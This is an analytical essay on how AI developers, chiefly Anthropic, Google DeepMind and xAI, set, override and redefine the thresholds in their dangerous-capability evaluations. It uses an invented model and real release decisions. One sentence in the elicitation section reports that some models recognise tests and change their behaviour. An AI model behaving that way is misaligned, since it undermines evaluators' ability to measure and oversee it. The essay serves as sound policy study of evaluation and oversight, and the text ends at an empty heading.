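# When AI developers may override their own dangerous-capability test results

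## What a capability threshold result is, and what counts as overriding it

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes the dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Most of them cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The policies were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have started to require them.

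The core of a framework is an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. (Karnofsky helped METR work out the idea in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.) The commitment is appealing partly because people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree to it. It requires the safeguards as soon as a model has the capability, however early that is, and requires little beyond testing if no model ever does.

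People at the company have to decide whether the "if" has come true. A test gives them a score, and they must judge whether that score means the model can, for example, help an amateur build a weapon. Their formal decision that the model has or has not crossed the threshold is called the determination.

### One model, from threat to safeguards

Heron is an invented model whose developer is worried about biological weapons. The staff begin with a threat scenario in which someone with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory experience wants to make and release a known pathogen but lacks an expert to ask. Heron might serve as that expert.

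Developers use the threat to write a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Heron's developer words it as "can significantly help a person with basic technical training to make and release a biological weapon". Real thresholds are similar. In the policies that METR compares, Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's is whether it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes such definitions as largely qualitative. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that they leave room to adapt while the science is young. Karnofsky gives a more exact example than most, in which an amateur with perhaps $50,000 and six months would have,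 say, a better than 10% chance of success.

The direct test would be to give amateurs the model and some equipment and count how many produced and released a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. A human expert can play the part of a future AI to show where amateurs get stuck. Or the developer can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the most common approach when he wrote.

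Heron's developer picks two tests. The cheaper one is a set of 300 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% triggers closer review, and this alert threshold is set below the capability threshold. The closer review is a trial in which 80 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with Heron's help. The developer writes down in advance that Heron will count as over the capability threshold if the helped group succeeds at least twice as often as the other group.

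Heron scores 74% on the questions. In the trial, 12 of the 40 volunteers in the helped group finish, compared with 5 of the other 40, a success rate 2.4 times as high. These figures are the evaluation results. The staff write them up, and a committee then makes the determination, which is the decision about what the results mean. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, has the same step. A committee and an outside organisation review the report, ask for more if they need it, and make "a final determination" about which capabilities they can rule out.

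If the committee finds Heron over the threshold, the developer adds filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run Heron without the filters. The developer does not release Heron until both safeguards are in place.

### Why a score is only a stand-in

The quick tests are designed to be easier than the real task. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to coach an amateur through a weapons project, so a low score supports a rule-out, a finding that the model is safely below the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the threshold.

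A low score tells us more than a high one, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 95 in 100 models with the dangerous capability would reach 60% on Heron's questions, and that 20 in 100 models without it would too. Someone who initially sees a 10% chance that Heron has the capability should lower that estimate to under 1% after a low score (the odds shrink by a factor of 0.80/0.05, or 16). A high score should raise it only to about 35% (the odds grow by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75), which justifies a closer look but doesn't settle whether Heron has the capability. These figures assume that the test works properly, and three things commonly go wrong.

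Weak elicitation can make capable models fail a test. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through better prompts, extra training, access to tools, and removing its habit of refusing dangerous requests. If half of capable models score below 60% because of weak elicitation, and the other figure stays the same, a low score reduces the 10% probability that a model is capable only to about 6.5%, which is hardly enough to rule the capability out. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Better prompting may not fix this.

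A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. If 95 in 100 harmless models also pass Heron's questions, a pass does not change the odds that a model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its framework, reported roughly this problem in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

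Tests also leave out parts of the real task. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, break a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Heron's test covers perhaps two of those stages, and only through 300 written questions. The score overstates the danger if the missing parts are the hard ones, or if the model has memorised answers from its training data. It understates the danger if Heron would be most useful for something the questions don't cover, such as diagnosing a failed culture from a photograph. For biology, there is little evidence to fill this gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage as a key missing input.

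Capability is also distinct from harm. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as a proxy for risk, which developers use because they can measure it more reliably than risk itself. A model could cross the threshold but cause little harm if suppliers refused to sell the necessary materials. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that capability criteria are poorly suited to risks that do not show up in a model's performance at all. So a committee that departs from a score may be correcting the test or disagreeing with the threshold, and it could be right about one and wrong about the other.

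### Five kinds of judgment

An override is a determination that differs from the one the evaluation result would give under the rule fixed in advance. People also use the word "judgment" for several related acts, each of which leaves different evidence for an outsider to check. Each example below is a separate version of Heron's story.

| Act | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Downward override | The helped volunteers succeed 2.4 times as often, but the committee decides the task was too easy and classes Heron as below the threshold. |
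| Upward override | They succeed only 1.4 times as often, but the committee finds Heron's advice alarmingly good and classes it as over. |
| Filling a gap | Every recent model passes the questions, the trial will not finish before launch, and the committee decides after talking to biologists. |
| Threshold redefinition | The company raises the required ratio from two to three, and Heron's 2.4 now falls short. |
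| Relaxing the response | The committee agrees that Heron is over the threshold and releases it with weaker filters than the framework lists. |

Only the upward and downward overrides contradict a result, and whether a decision counts as one depends on how the developer wrote the rule. The framework required only a closer review after Heron's 74% result, so a committee that reviews the model and clears it has followed the framework as written. That seems fair if the review produced new evidence, but if the committee only reinterpreted the same 74%, the effect is hard to distinguish from a downward override.

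When no test is informative, there is no result to override, and the outcome depends on how the framework handles uncertainty. Amazon's policy, in METR's collection, applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to be confident that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Treating a model as over a threshold because nobody can rule it out is a precautionary classification. Anthropic's wording required this classification after an inconclusive result, but under Amazon's wording it would be an upward override. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers strengthened safeguards in 2025 because new models had set off early warnings or because the developers could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

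Threshold redefinition is the hardest of the five to see from outside, because the determination that follows complies with the new rule. It is also ordinary practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes how the company merged two thresholds for automated AI research in February 2026. By August, the changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer can have good reasons to change a threshold, because one written in 2023 may describe the danger badly by 2026. The change is more questionable when a particular model is about to cross the existing threshold.

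Frameworks often include clauses that let a developer relax its response to a threshold result. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated officer could approve interim measures, provided these gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser. It recommends a level of security for each threshold, but also lets the company "otherwise assess" that a model's security is adequate, for example because it matches the security of comparable models. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) had already said that the plan for a model that sets off an early warning should weigh benefits as well as risks.

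### Fixed triggers or discretion

The main argument for a fixed trigger is that a company sets it before knowing which product it will delay. Koessler and colleagues point out that once the model exists, with a launch date and competitors close behind, the company has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable. Standards can also drift unintentionally as people get used to each new model. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes asking what one would have committed to in 2020 and acting on that, which its author thinks would require companies to pause now.

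A fixed trigger also pushes a company to improve its safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of rewriting Anthropic's framework, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes the old version led the company to build stronger protections against misuse than it otherwise would have. This is one insider's view, and nobody can check what Anthropic would have done without a framework. But the view is more persuasive because Karnofsky is arguing for looser commitments. Outsiders also relied on the commitments. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit promise and that people should hold the company to it.

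On the other hand, tests can be wrong or go out of date, and a rule tied to a bad test will consistently give bad answers. Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed. He argues that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable will work to meet its letter and neglect its purpose. Anthropic had already left some thresholds out of its earlier policy because, by the time models reached those capabilities, evidence might show that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Koessler and colleagues favour setting criteria in advance, but for now they want those criteria to inform decisions without determining them.

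The two sides disagree most sharply about how a trigger with severe consequences affects the people reading the results. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He sees this pressure as a reason to loosen the consequences. Williams and Freund also take the incentive seriously, but warn that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A defender of fixed triggers could draw the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's account, because those higher thresholds were qualitative and pressure can only influence a determination that leaves room for interpretation. A numerical trigger would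 leave less room, but some of the pressure would shift to the choice of test and to how hard the staff try to elicit a high score.

Following a threshold rule and letting people override it both lead to mistakes, so pointing out one method's mistakes doesn't settle which is better. That depends on how often people improve on a rule when they depart from it, and on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. Researchers have measured the first of these for decades in settings where officials override statistical risk scores.

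## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have a few years of published decisions but no comparable statistics on their own overrides. Anthropic's record is the longest, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Over that time the company replaced its promise to act on particular test scores with a promise to argue in writing that its models were safe enough.

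### Version 1.0: a trigger and a pause

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. The company placed its own models in ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but added little to what a search engine could provide. ASL-3 was for a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

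Anthropic planned to test for ASL-3 during training each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and to test again every three months. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. The company wanted its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that just missed the trigger at 99 units could reach at most 396 before the next round, about a third short of the danger point. Training could therefore continue while staff ran the tests.

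When a test triggered, the next step depended on whether the company had already built the ASL-3 containment measures, which were mostly protections against theft of the model's weights. If it had, it would switch them on and carry on training. If it had not, it would pause training and work out whether the model was really close to ASL-3 or whether the test had been "overly conservative". There were three possible outcomes:

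- The test had triggered much too early, with a gap of more than sixfold, and the model was not close to ASL-3. Staff would write new tests and revise the policy before training resumed.
- The model was close to ASL-3. Training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and put the containment measures in place.
- The model had already passed ASL-3. Staff would lock down its weights immediately, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

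Version 1.0 made the first outcome, a downward override, fairly difficult. Anthropic could set aside its trigger, but it had to put the model on hold while staff wrote a replacement test. The board also had to approve the revised policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

Anthropic had no test score for biological weapons that it could override. It had only a plan to decide which attackers and attacks to worry about, then which capabilities would significantly help them, and then what to measure. It warned that people disagreed about every step. Only the self-replication threshold had a number. For that threshold, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as planting a backdoor in a small language model, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least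 once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

### Version 2.0: a written case

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the idea of specifying tests in advance. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because a fixed test might miss a new risk or trigger too early, and because the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also turned the self-replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but no longer require stronger safeguards, because it now thought capabilities at that level did not need ASL-3. This threshold redefinition removed the only trigger that had a number.

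AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an unofficial archive copy of version 2.0, has the steps that replaced the triggers. Staff first check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested fully. It counts as such if its effective compute has grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have built up. If neither is true, they can normally stop there. Otherwise they have to make a case with four parts:

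- They have identified the most likely and most damaging threats.
- Their tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
- Someone with realistic resources, including a way around the model's refusals or a stolen copy, could not get enough useful help from it.
- They have estimated how far further training and better elicitation will raise the results before the next round.

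The staff put all this into a Capability Report, in which they argue that the model is far enough below the threshold. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who together decide whether it is. If they decide to deploy the model, they must first share the report with the board and the Trust. If the company cannot make the case, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

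The October 2024 policy was stricter than version 1.0 about uncertain results. A model now counted as dangerous until somebody had argued convincingly that it was not, rather than safe until a test triggered. But the new policy also gave executives more power. Two of them could decide what the evidence meant and then inform the board, whereas setting aside a trigger in 2023 would have needed the board's approval. Outsiders also could not know beforehand which scores would lead to which decision.

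Two readers argued about this on an online forum when version 2.0 came out. One, who was critical of the new version, thought version 1.0 had at least tried to draw red lines, even if the "overly conservative" clause let the company move them afterwards. In version 2.0, the critic said, the "if" depended on the personal judgment of two executives, one of whom had a huge incentive to release models, and employees would design the tests as they went along.

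The other reader replied that version 1.0 had never fully specified its tests either, or promised to design them before a training run. This reader also thought the critic had misunderstood the executives' role. The executives receive a report that already argues the model is below the threshold, so they can only veto that conclusion. But the same reader worried about the clause on interim measures, which seemed to let the company run a dangerous model more or less indefinitely with substitute safeguards.

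The critic accepted both corrections but maintained that the "if" had become weaker. Version 1.0 had aimed for conditions based on specific results, such as passing half the tasks, and version 2.0 replaced them with an internal process that outsiders could not see. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along, and was disappointed to see this become official policy.

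The surviving complaint is right about self-replication, where a number did disappear, but it is weaker for biology, which never had one. The defender reads the text on the veto correctly, but this is less reassuring in practice because the report's writers work for the chief executive. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models lack dangerous capabilities suggests that this pressure could affect a report long before it reaches anyone with a veto.

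### The lapses of the first year

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0 and listed four failures to meet the letter of the policy.

In the simplest case, Anthropic had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and said that staff had used the time to improve their elicitation. This breached procedure but was not an override, since nobody set aside a result.

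Anthropic had also replaced the sample tasks for self-replication with others that it considered a better test of the same ability. It acknowledged that version 1.0 could be read as requiring a policy update, and therefore board approval, before such a change. The requirement was ambiguous because Anthropic had called the tasks placeholders in version 1.0 and predicted that they would change substantially. Of the four lapses, this one is the closest to an override. It counts as threshold redefinition, which includes changing the test for a threshold, though Anthropic did not report that any model had passed or was about to pass the original tasks.

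Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic's examples were best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Version 1.0 had promised something close to the best techniques available. Leaving out basic techniques doesn't override a result, but it can have a similar effect because it lowers the score, so the people making the determination may see nothing to override. Anthropic considered the risk low and said that its internal Capability Report had disclosed the gaps.

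In one domain that Anthropic did not name, staff had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict a buffer with confidence. They used their judgment instead, based on observation and rough predictions. The buffer was meant to guarantee that a model which had not triggered a test was still well short of danger. Without it, a negative result did not show how far the model was from danger.

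None of the four lapses was an upward or downward override in the strict sense. Anthropic judged that all of them posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the three-day delay but harder to check for the missing elicitation, since only a better test could show how much the weaker one had missed. Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance. Three of the four lapses led to a looser rule. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts, and dropped the requirement to name its tests in advance. It had respectable reasons for each change (it had found, for example, that quarterly deadlines led to rushed testing), but a developer that relaxes a rule after breaking it can usually find a respectable reason to do so.

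### Claude Opus 4 and the trial that could not rule it out

Anthropic first made a decision based on its rule about uncertain results in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under version 2.2 of the policy. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it would be unable to rule out the danger, and said it would apply the safeguards anyway.

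The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use one of the Claude models with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

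Anthropic set two cut-offs based on its threat analysis. The model would create significant additional risk if the groups with Claude scored at least five times as high as the control group, and the risk would stay acceptable if they scored no more than 2.8 times as high. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (1.70 times as high), and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (2.53 times as high). Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

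Both models were therefore on the acceptable side of the lower cut-off. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Claude Opus 4's result was too close to rule out ASL-3, and the arithmetic supports that decision. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the same 63% would have put Claude Opus 4 exactly on the line. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have brought the average down that far. Anthropic reported margins of 13 points either way for both groups, much wider than this 2.5-point difference.

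The upper cut-off, an uplift of five times, was impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced an uplift of only four times. Anthropic had an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial's result could have cleared a model or been inconclusive, but it could not have shown that a model was over the threshold.

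Anthropic had other tests as well, and they did not all point the same way.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
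| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps toward a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried before.

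One team at Anthropic wrote up the results and a second team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed. They ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards but could not rule out the need for ASL-3, the level below. Although they did not find that the model had crossed the threshold, they released it with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action".

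Whether this was an override depends on which rule one applies. The company overrode the trial's own cut-off upward, treating the model as dangerous although its result of 2.53 was below 2.8. But it also complied with its policy, which required ASL-3 after an inconclusive result. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the decision both ways. It says that the company must apply the higher standard if it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, and a few lines later that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". The first statement fits the text of version 2.2 better.

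The decision on Claude Sonnet 4 got less attention, but it involved at least as much judgment. Sonnet scored in the middle zone on both of the long virology tasks, where Anthropic's rule called for more evidence. It also beat the experts on the image questions, which met Anthropic's threshold for that test. Anthropic discounted this result because it considered the test saturated, since the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests in biology had saturated but treated this one as an exception. The experts scored 22.1%, so the test may still have plenty of room to distinguish between models that beat them.

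Clearing Sonnet 4 was a downward override on that one test. It was probably reasonable, because the uplift was low and Deloitte found that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. But the argument from saturation works only if Anthropic was right to clear Sonnet 3.7. The trial evidence was also weaker for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4, because participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned further testing and did not expect it to change the outcome.

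The Opus decision shows that Anthropic was willing to classify a model upwards when one of its main trials had come out on the safe side. It doesn't prove that a company will make the cautious choice when its tests are unclear, because Anthropic already had the safeguards ready. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had begun work on them in anticipation of future models, although Sonnet 3.7 did not need them. They included classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and more than 100 security controls. With these ready, the precaution meant some extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions. If they had been six months away, it would have meant a long delay or a search for interim measures, and nobody outside the company can know how Anthropic would then have interpreted a result of 2.53.

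Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet in the month it first applied it. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a flaw in the filters is more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument is sensible for biological risks, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before it needed to meet the standard.

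Anthropic said at the time that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, the safeguards became permanent policy. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 commits the company to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

### Rewording the threshold for novel weapons

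The threshold in the Opus case concerned amateurs and known weapons. Anthropic has a second threshold, introduced in version 2.1 in March 2025, for help with novel weapons, which are harder to make and potentially much worse. Under version 2.2, a model crossed this threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up work the programme could already do, or sharply lowering the technical barriers.

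Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0 in February 2026, including the rules for approving and reviewing determinations. On May 26, it changed the threshold for novel weapons again in version 3.3. A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the human experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes could use such a model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. Without it (or with only the AI models of 2023), the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

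The new wording is broader than the 2025 wording in one respect, because the team no longer has to belong to a state, but it is narrower in the kind of help that counts. For example, a state programme that already employs a leading specialist might use a model to finish in one year instead of five. In 2025 that would have counted as substantially accelerating an existing process, but it apparently would not count under the new wording, because the model has not replaced the specialist. Some of these differences may date from the February rewrite.

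The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. In 2025 Anthropic expected that crossing it would require ASL-4 safeguards, which the company had not yet defined. By 2026 the company itself planned to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends considerably tighter security for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting it alone.

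Anthropic's only stated reason for the May change was "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a case for this, because useful AI models speed up almost all scientific work, and a threshold that counted any acceleration would be a poor measure of danger. Biologists can, by contrast, at least discuss the shortage of specialists concretely. But the announcement did not name any model or test result behind the change, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a particular model was about to cross the old threshold.

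In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thinks that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He is not very worried about moderate speed-ups, for the same reason that they make a poor threshold. He worries more about acceleration of tenfold or more, and most about models that let people do what they otherwise could not. The new wording covers much of the worry about new abilities but seems to leave out the one about acceleration. He also doubts that help for well-resourced groups matters only when they could not have succeeded alone, since making a weapon much easier to build is also dangerous.

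Mowshowitz also objects to the way companies change their rules. He says he takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. He would expect a company to modify a threshold or find another way around it if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it was technically below. He sees some of both in Anthropic's handling of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. In his view, the company "moved some goalposts" when the evidence pointed to substantial uplift, but it also put extremely strict filters on biology.

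Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far, and he does not want to ban companies from loosening their rules. He argues that if they could never do so, they would never write strict ones. But he wants the bar for such changes to be much higher, especially when a company changes a rule in response to a pending event, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons why a result should not count. He wants companies to honour a threshold even after they come to think it is mistaken, and to make some real sacrifices to do so. Version 1.0 required a sacrifice of this kind, since a model that had set off a trigger had to wait until the board approved a better test. In 2026 the board must still approve changes to the policy, but models no longer have to wait for its approval.

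## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and xAI's fixed numbers

Anthropic replaced fixed triggers with written arguments. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, still uses triggers, but setting one off only starts a review, so its staff make their most important judgment after the results come in. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has tied release to particular numbers, so its staff make their most important judgment earlier, when they choose the test and the pass mark.

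### An alarm, then a review

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each one describes the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to some severe harm. For example, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company does not quantify "severe".

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold a little below each Critical Capability Level (CCL). The gap serves the same purpose as Anthropic's sixfold buffer in 2023. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL, consult outside experts "as needed", and write a response plan.

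Most of the consequences depend on that second step. If the reviewers find that a model has reached a CCL, the company must write a safety case (a checkable argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable), and an internal body must accept it before release. If they find that it has not, the company treats the risk as acceptable without a safety case.

This outline dates from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, which had CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind (2024) summarised the plan as testing often enough to get notice before a model reached a CCL, and applying a mitigation plan once a model set off the warning. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, the company expected safeguards to be central to "most response plans", which allows for plans without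 them.

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), if a model triggered an alert while still "quite distant" from the critical capability level (CCL), the response plan might consist of extra capability assessments. The company acknowledged that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and said it would judge safeguards "holistically", balancing safety with innovation.

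### Gemini 3 Pro sets off the cyber alert

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example of the procedure. The company tests cyber skills with challenges that require the model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its first set has 50 challenges, 12 of them at the level of an experienced professional. Each challenge tests a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

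Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved those properly too, and the company counted them. The result put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold.

The company counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any one of 10 to 200 attempts. This is a rigorous way to test for danger, but even with a clear score, the result depends heavily on how many attempts the tester chooses to allow. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

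The reviewers then turned to a second set of 13 challenges, which simulate whole attacks. The model has to scout a network, exploit one weakness, map what lies behind it and exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the cyber CCL and released it, but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

The framework requires only a review after an alert, and the reviewers had new evidence, so this was not a downward override. Google DeepMind had also commissioned the harder challenges because it expected the first set to become too easy for models, not to explain away an awkward score.

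A score of 0 out of 13 is still weaker evidence than it sounds. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to solve a fifth of such attacks would have about a 5% chance of failing all of them. The bigger problem is that the CCL concerns help to human attackers, and a model can help them greatly without completing an attack alone. A model that could complete four of an attack's five stages, leaving the other to a competent criminal, would score zero on this test. Google DeepMind itself thinks AI would make attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the key skills, but an end-to-end score doesn't measure partial automation.

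Zero is also the easiest score to interpret. It is unclear how the reviewers would have judged 3 out of 13, and the company described the results as preliminary, with more details to come. The second stage has no pass mark set in advance, so reviewers could misjudge a result without visibly breaking a rule.

The first stage is becoming less useful because successive models keep setting off the cyber alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did so before Gemini 3 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a commentary on Google's own card, reports the same outcome for the next model, which exceeded the alert threshold but stayed below the CCL, with safeguards kept in place. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the reviewers' judgment.

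### The biology alert that stopped going off

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, was the first model to set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL. In such cases, the company labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. This precautionary classification is much like the one Anthropic had made for Claude Opus 4. After further analysis, Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL.

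Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert, although it did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research questions. It made a notable gain over Deep Think on the questions about cloning DNA. Its score on a virology troubleshooting test did not change significantly.

Google DeepMind had changed the alert. Under version 3.0 of the framework, it tried to estimate the extra harm a model would cause in the real world, whereas before it had concentrated on capability in isolation. It described the new approach as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". This is threshold redefinition, but it applies to the alert and, on this evidence, not to the determination about Deep Think.

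There is a good argument for the change, because a high score on knowledge questions is only weak evidence of danger. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and that its answers lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need. Outside testers working on chemical and biological risks found that the model sometimes hindered people with little training more than it helped them. Google DeepMind based what it called a "holistic, expert-led decision" on these findings, and it kept the CBRN safeguards anyway.

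So users of Gemini 3 Pro probably lost no protection, but the recalibration changed what the framework required. While an alert is on, staff must assess how close the model is to the CCL and write a response plan. Once a recalibration has switched the alert off, safeguards continue only by the company's choice.

### Version 3.1 and Gemini 4

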